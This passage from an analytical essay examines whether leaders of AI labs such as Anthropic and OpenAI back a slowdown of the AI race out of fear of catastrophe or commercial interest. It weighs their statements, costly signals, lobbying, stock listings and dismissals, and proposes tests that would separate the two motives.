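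### How much depends on the calibration

Gan's finding that the prize drives the race follows partly from the model's assumptions. Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets how strongly the prize depends on speed so that labs choose that share. The size of the effect also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest for the prize closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule if this is done first, but only 39% if each lab already takes full account of the danger from its own research.

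The 75% probability of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and is much higher than most estimates. When Gan repeats the calculation with 25%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, still a large improvement, and the contest accounts for less than half the gap on average. Below about 11.8%, no setting for the prize makes labs choose to spend half their computing power on research, because they would spend more even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, so the model can't reproduce its starting point at the risk the typical researcher expects.

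The common rule's research share of 0.06% isn't a realistic target either. The race still ends after 69 months only because computing power doubles every six months and is about 2,900 times larger by then. Labs under such a rule would be unlikely to keep buying chips at that rate unless customers paid for them. The version of the rule that delays the end of the race by at most a year is much closer to Amodei's hope for an extra year or two, but it still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe.

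Gan also leaves out what labs earn from customers during the race. Slowing down would cost a lab less than Gan's model implies if the lab could get a good price for the capacity freed by a cap, and more if customers would pay only for better AI models.

The number of competitors may be the most serious problem for a voluntary agreement. In Gan's model, two racing labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four or five put in 95%, the most they can. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* models only two firms. If one of five frontier labs cheated, a grim trigger would require the other four to restart the race, and each would first have to be sure what the fifth was doing.

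## Whether the labs' support is strategic: evidence from words and conduct

The leaders of a lab might support a pacing agreement because they fear what AI will do, because they expect their company to profit, or both. We would expect leaders motivated only by fear to support pacing even when it costs their company money, and leaders motivated only by profit to drop it once it stops being profitable.

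Evidence helps to choose between these hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than under another. If a leader who fears AI is three times as likely to do something as a leader who cares only about profit, seeing it done triples the odds that the leader fears AI rather than cares only about profit. If both are equally likely to do it, the odds stay the same, however good or bad it looks. The answer may differ between companies, and between people at the same company.

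### Amodei's change of position

In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the risks of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its warnings, but the remedies did not include a substantial slowdown. Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI was too simple, and that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democratic countries slowed down. He could not see how anyone would persuade those countries to stop. He did propose denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, which he thought would give democracies a buffer to build AI more carefully and make a "slight moderation" of its development possible. Less than eight months later, he urged the whole industry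 to slow down.

The reversal is smaller than it looks, because he had already allowed for a slightly slower pace, still calls a halt infeasible, and would slow American labs only as far as their lead over China allows. But the extra year or two he now hopes for is more than a slight slowdown.

The two reasons he gave in September were the faster progress since the summer and the Hugging Face attack. Both explain why slowing down had become more desirable, but neither resolves his January objection that slowing down substantially couldn't work. His plan now relies on export controls to hold China back and on evaluators to check compliance. But he had already proposed the export controls in January, so they alone can't explain why he came to think a larger slowdown was possible.

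If fear of AI motivated him, he would probably change his mind at about this time. The attack certainly happened, and the evaluator METR found that Anthropic's research had accelerated. But a commercial motive could also explain the timing. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that by September Anthropic was winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row and a claimed potential market of $30 trillion. The leading company has more to gain from an agreement that keeps every company in its current position.

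Anthropic was also under pressure. Four days before the essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from the company and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, a former employer, of acting irresponsibly. Saying nothing might have damaged Anthropic's reputation and led more staff to leave. The change of position is therefore only modest evidence that concern for safety motivated the company.

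Amodei's claim that coordination need not sacrifice commercial advantage is weaker evidence still, because a leader with either motive might make it.

### Whether years of warnings count

Amodei defends himself partly by pointing to his record. He wrote in November that he was already working on AI's risks in 2016. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven people left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough, though some former employees said personal conflicts between Altman and Amodei also played a part. The new company had a safety team before releasing any product. Amodei adds that Anthropic kept asking for regulation even when critics accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture.

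Amodei had no company to protect in 2016, so his early warnings are good evidence that he has long believed in the danger. They are weaker evidence about why he supports pacing, because he held that belief for about ten years without supporting a slowdown.

His later warnings also served Anthropic's commercial interests more than the defence suggests. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top", and it works only because responsible conduct attracts people. But if a reputation for caution brings Anthropic staff and customers, a purely commercial company would want that reputation too.

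### Costly signals

A costly signal is an act that is worthwhile only for someone who means what they say. Suppose a lab would gain 10 from appearing to care about safety, but would lose 15 through the act of restraint needed to show it. A lab that cares only about profit would end up 5 worse off, so it won't do it. A lab that also values the extra safety at 8 would end up 3 better off, so it will. If the act lost them only 6, both labs would do it, so it wouldn't show which one cares about safety.

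Most endorsements of pacing require very little sacrifice. Grech (2026) observes in *Dario Is Right* that Musk's three words of support required none. Two days later Trump called the premise a "sick conspiracy", and by 17 September Musk had not defended it.

Admitting embedded evaluators is a bigger sacrifice for a lab. Under Amodei's plan, outsiders get offices, badges and company laptops, so they can see a lab's secrets and report its accidents. A profit-seeking lab might accept this if its rivals did the same, but Anthropic committed itself before any rival had, which is more likely if its leaders care about safety. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic could not reverse the commitment. Karpf cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR is understaffed, isn't really independent of Anthropic, and has no authority there that the company can't revoke.

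Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to secure its model weights (the trained parameters) against theft and to improve its alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. He called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

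Still, a company with no interest in safety would also want to protect its most valuable property from theft. Outsiders also can't easily check the length of the delay, because they don't know when Anthropic would otherwise have started.

Anthropic's other new restraint is less burdensome. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on better ones. A lab that trained four such models a year would wait eight weeks in total, and could keep using its older models during the waits. Amodei describes the wait as experimental and as a small first step towards a speed limit.

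In October Amodei gave a longer list of Anthropic's sacrifices in reply to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate who had criticised the company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the exchange. The list includes strict safeguards against biological weapons, the delayed release of Mythos, support for California's AI safety law SB 53, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund. Mowshowitz agrees that these were large sacrifices, but thinks that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest an ulterior motive for each.

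Together, these acts make it unlikely that Anthropic's leaders care only about profit. But few of them involve slowing research, so it remains unclear how much the company would give up for pacing.

### OpenAI's delayed listing

In an interview published on the day of Amodei's first essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he called it "an ill-advised moment" to do so, given everything happening with safety. He also said that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

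A delay would be a costly signal if OpenAI had given up a listing it otherwise wanted. But *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026* (Stan, 2026) shows that the company had been indicating a 2027 listing for months. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, had told staff that it would list in 2027 or sooner. In June, Altman had reportedly turned down an earlier listing at a lower price because he wanted a valuation of $1 trillion. The market was also discouraging. Ma recalls that SpaceX's shares jumped after its listing and then quickly tumbled.

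OpenAI would therefore probably have waited under any of the three hypotheses. It could raise money privately in the meantime. As Stan says, the earlier explanations don't make the safety explanation false.

Altman's announcement that OpenAI was delaying its IPO may have helped the company commercially. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) noted in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that the announcement put pressure on Amodei, who was warning about the pace of AI while preparing to take Anthropic public.

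### State laws and liability

A company that wanted lenient rules would probably ask for a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws, and for protection from lawsuits if it complies. Amodei opposes both in his November essay. He writes that a federal law should be "primarily a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, he adds that obeying an AI law should not shield companies from liability for harm they cause through carelessness. California had sued OpenAI two weeks earlier, so the risk of liability was real.

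His opposition to overriding state laws goes back to at least 2025, when he publicly fought an attempt to stop states from regulating AI without a federal law to replace their rules. But Anthropic's lobbying in 2026 was less clear-cut. A draft bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices, and that leaked in October, would have overridden parts of state safety law. Critics also said that the government would have had to meet too high a burden of proof before it could block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz doubted that the bill was better than no law.

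*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, saying that the company would accept only a narrow override of state laws, and only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He added that some members of Congress would not pass a bill that did nothing to constrain regulation. He also said that Anthropic planned to revise the draft so that states clearly kept a role in areas such as standards for evaluators.

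A company's private requests to legislators are usually better evidence than its chief executive's published writing, so the draft weakens the case based on Amodei's words about state law. The case based on liability is stronger because, according to Cimino, the draft also preserved the states' common law on liability, so the private request matches the public essay on this point.

A purely commercial lab would have little reason to argue for staying exposed to lawsuits. It might do so if it thought lawsuits would hurt smaller rivals more, but giving up legal protection is an expensive way to gain that advantage.

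### New models, chips and a weaker pledge

OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models after calling for a slower race, and OpenAI took less than two months to replace GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had shelved on safety grounds. Altman and Amodei had promised only to slow down, though the releases would count heavily against them if they had promised to stop. They wanted an agreement because a lab that slows down alone loses customers. New releases are therefore likely under all three hypotheses.

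Calvin criticised Anthropic for, among other things, $500 billion in computing deals, a team to design its own chips, and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call for pacing. The timing makes them poor evidence that he was insincere in September. But Anthropic filed its prospectus after that call, and Mowshowitz reads it as still putting recursive self-improvement at the centre of the business plan. Companies can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so it is a better guide to Anthropic's plans than an essay.

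A change in Anthropic's safety policy is more awkward. Senator Sanders recalled in a letter to the labs, which Mowshowitz reproduces, that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to scale outpaced its safety procedures. OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. Calvin pointed out that the third version of Anthropic's policy dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

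A leader who cared only about profit would want to drop such a promise as it got closer to costing money. A leader who feared AI might drop it too, expecting less careful labs to take over if Anthropic stopped. The researcher Geoffrey Irving disputes that reasoning. He argued in August that AI had become dangerous enough for a lab to stop capability research alone, and that this would make it easier for others to stop. Anthropic was most likely to weaken the promise if commercial interest had at least some influence, but the change doesn't rule out a real fear of AI.

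### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Nolan reports that its market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of the first day and then fell closer to $1 trillion. The prospectus had warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", but disclosing a risk also protects a company from later claims that it hid one.

Karpf wrote in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". The listing is good evidence that money matters to Anthropic, but only weak evidence against concern for safety. A chief executive who cared only about profit would almost certainly have gone ahead, and one who feared AI might have done so too, because Anthropic needs money to stay at the frontier and Amodei believes that a leading company has the most influence over how others behave.

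If shareholders could now forbid a slowdown, that would be more damaging. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way*, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that Anthropic seems to want Wall Street's money without giving investors much say. That arrangement could let the company accept losses for the sake of safety, but it could also let the founders do what they like for any other reason.

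### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust", saying that its investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

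The three researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a joint letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals are almost no evidence of its motives for supporting pacing, because any company might fire people who mishandled its secrets. The dismissals count against OpenAI's sincerity if the researchers are right, because the company would have been punishing employees for how they dealt with an outside evaluator a month after Altman's September promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access. The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and the people who decided on the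 dismissals may not be the people who decided to support pacing.

### Who supports pacing and who stands to gain

If the commercial hypothesis is right, companies will support pacing when it suits their position in the race. Some of the evidence fits this. Musk signed the 2023 open letter asking the leading labs to pause, and founded xAI the same year. A pause would have given a newcomer time to catch up, and slower progress at the frontier in 2026 would do the same. Meta, where Shengjia Zhao works, could also benefit in this way, although the staff statement that Zhao signed in July did not commit the company to anything.

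The two leading labs have also emphasised different limits. OpenAI proposed common ceilings, which let followers catch up, while Amodei proposed a speed limit, which tends to preserve a lead. If Anthropic is ahead, as Karpf thinks, each company has favoured the kind of limit that suits it better. But the proposals also match the concerns each company has stated. Altman and Brockman worry about AI getting too far beyond human understanding, which depends on how capable it is, while Amodei worries about AI improving too fast.

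Companies and investors that depend on rapid growth, such as Nvidia and the backers of AI startups, have more reason than the labs to resist a slowdown. Commercial interest may well shape their positions, so critics of a slowdown can have mixed motives too, but this is no evidence that the labs' support is insincere.

The support of the labs' staff is harder to explain by commercial motives alone. Most of the July signatories had no say over company strategy and would gain little personally from a cartel, except through any shares they held. Some also described fears that a company would be unlikely to choose as marketing. Drake Thomas of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at about 40%, and called the estimate very approximate.

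Resignations are stronger evidence of sincerity because people give up their jobs. Coxon spoke in November at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters, where more than 100 people demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. But Coxon left because Anthropic seemed reckless, so Coxon's sincerity is not evidence of Amodei's. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers Adler knows think Anthropic is the company "most likely" to get everyone killed.

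Staff opinion also gives executives a commercial reason to support pacing. If a lab's best researchers fear AI and can easily find work elsewhere, a chief executive who ignores their concerns might lose them. Employees' sincere fear can therefore lead even an executive who cares only about profit to ask for a slowdown.

### Why mixed motives are hard to separate

A simple formula shows why the evidence so far leaves so much open. Let *C* be the change in a lab's profit from an agreement, and let *S* be the harm that its leader thinks the agreement would prevent, both in the same units. Let *w* be the weight that the leader gives to preventing harm compared with making profit. The leader supports the agreement if

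*C* + *w* × *S* > 0

A leader who cares only about profit has a *w* of zero. A leader who cares only about safety has a *w* so large that *C* makes no difference. Suppose that *S* is 40:

| Effect on the lab's profit | Leaders who would support the agreement |
|---|---|
| Gain of 10 | All of them |
| Loss of 10 | Those with *w* above 0.25 |
| Loss of 30 | Those with *w* above 0.75 |

A lab's support for an agreement shows that *w* is at least a certain size if the lab expects to lose from the agreement, but shows nothing about *w* if it expects to gain. Refusing an agreement can similarly show that *w* is below a certain size, but only if *S* is known. For example, Amodei may have refused to stop alone because he gives safety a low weight, or because he thinks stopping would prevent little harm, since rivals would carry on.

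Outsiders don't know *C* either. It depends on prices, rivals and the terms of the limit, and the lab's own leaders may be unsure of it. They may also have different reasons for supporting pacing. If a research chief supports it out of fear and a finance chief accepts it because it saves money, the company has both motives even though each leader has only one.

People find it easier to believe what suits them, so a leader whose company would profit from a slowdown might honestly overestimate the harm it would prevent. Vendrov (2026), in *Anthropic are the Good Guys*, recalls a paralysing "fear-greed complex" while working at Anthropic three years earlier, and now sees it everywhere in the San Francisco Bay Area. Someone who feels both may not be able to say whether the fear or the greed came first.

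The hypothesis that labs are motivated by both safety and profit fits almost any behaviour, so fitting the evidence is only weak support for it. Any sacrifice a lab makes can be put down to safety, and any refusal to profit. The hypothesis is worth testing only if it predicts how large a loss a lab would accept.

### What would separate them

The most useful observations would come from cases in which safety and profit pull in different directions:

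| Observation | Safety alone | Commercial interest alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading lab accepts a limit that binds it more than its followers | Likely | Very unlikely | Likely only if the loss is small |
| A lab keeps the same position after it falls behind or moves ahead | Likely | Unlikely | Possible, perhaps with changes to the terms |
| A lab gives evaluators powers that it cannot take back | Likely | Unlikely, unless rivals must do the same | Possible |
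| A lab uses most of the computing power freed by a cap for safety research | Likely | Very unlikely | Likely for part of it |
| An American lab would let Chinese rivals buy chips if they accepted the same limits and inspections | Likely, if inspectors can verify compliance | Unlikely | Possible |

The leading lab's support for a limit would be especially informative if the limit bound that lab more than its rivals. If a lab that is six months ahead accepts a ceiling at its current level until safety research catches up, its rivals can use the time to draw level, and the lab gives up an advantage that customers pay for. If the lab supported only a speed limit that kept its rivals six months behind, its support would be consistent with any of the three hypotheses.

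To interpret such a choice, outsiders would have to know which lab was ahead, counting unreleased models. Embedded evaluators could find this out. They could also check whether the leader was giving anything up, since a lab that had already run into technical difficulties might accept a limit it could not have exceeded anyway.

A change in which lab is ahead would provide another test. If Anthropic fell behind and then began to prefer common ceilings, or OpenAI moved ahead and began to prefer speed limits, commercial interest would be the more likely explanation. One switch wouldn't prove it, because Amodei's January essay and September reversal show that people can change their minds when the danger changes.

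### Why sincerity doesn't settle who should decide

Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to commercial ambition. His main argument is that even a sincere chief executive should not shape the rules for his own industry. He adds that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them if they got in its way.

His example is embedded evaluators. Supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it, and the threat of heavy fines gives their findings force. At Anthropic, he notes, even some entry-level jobs pay around $400,000. Evaluators who earned much less might hope to join the company they were checking, but matching its salaries would probably require money from people invested in its success. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed as a check on Enron. He would rather have regulators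 such as the FTC hold the labs liable for the harm their products cause.

This is a strong objection to voluntary evaluation and a weaker one to Amodei's later proposals. In November Amodei asked for a federal law that would require evaluators and keep companies liable, which is closer to what Karpf wants. But Anthropic's draft bill gives some support to Karpf's worry that companies will seek terms that suit them once legislators start writing the details. Congress could take technical advice from the labs without letting them draft the law.

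The labs' motives matter most while slowing down is voluntary, because the companies can stop when it becomes expensive. A law with independent inspectors and serious penalties would bind a lab even if its leaders wanted only profit.
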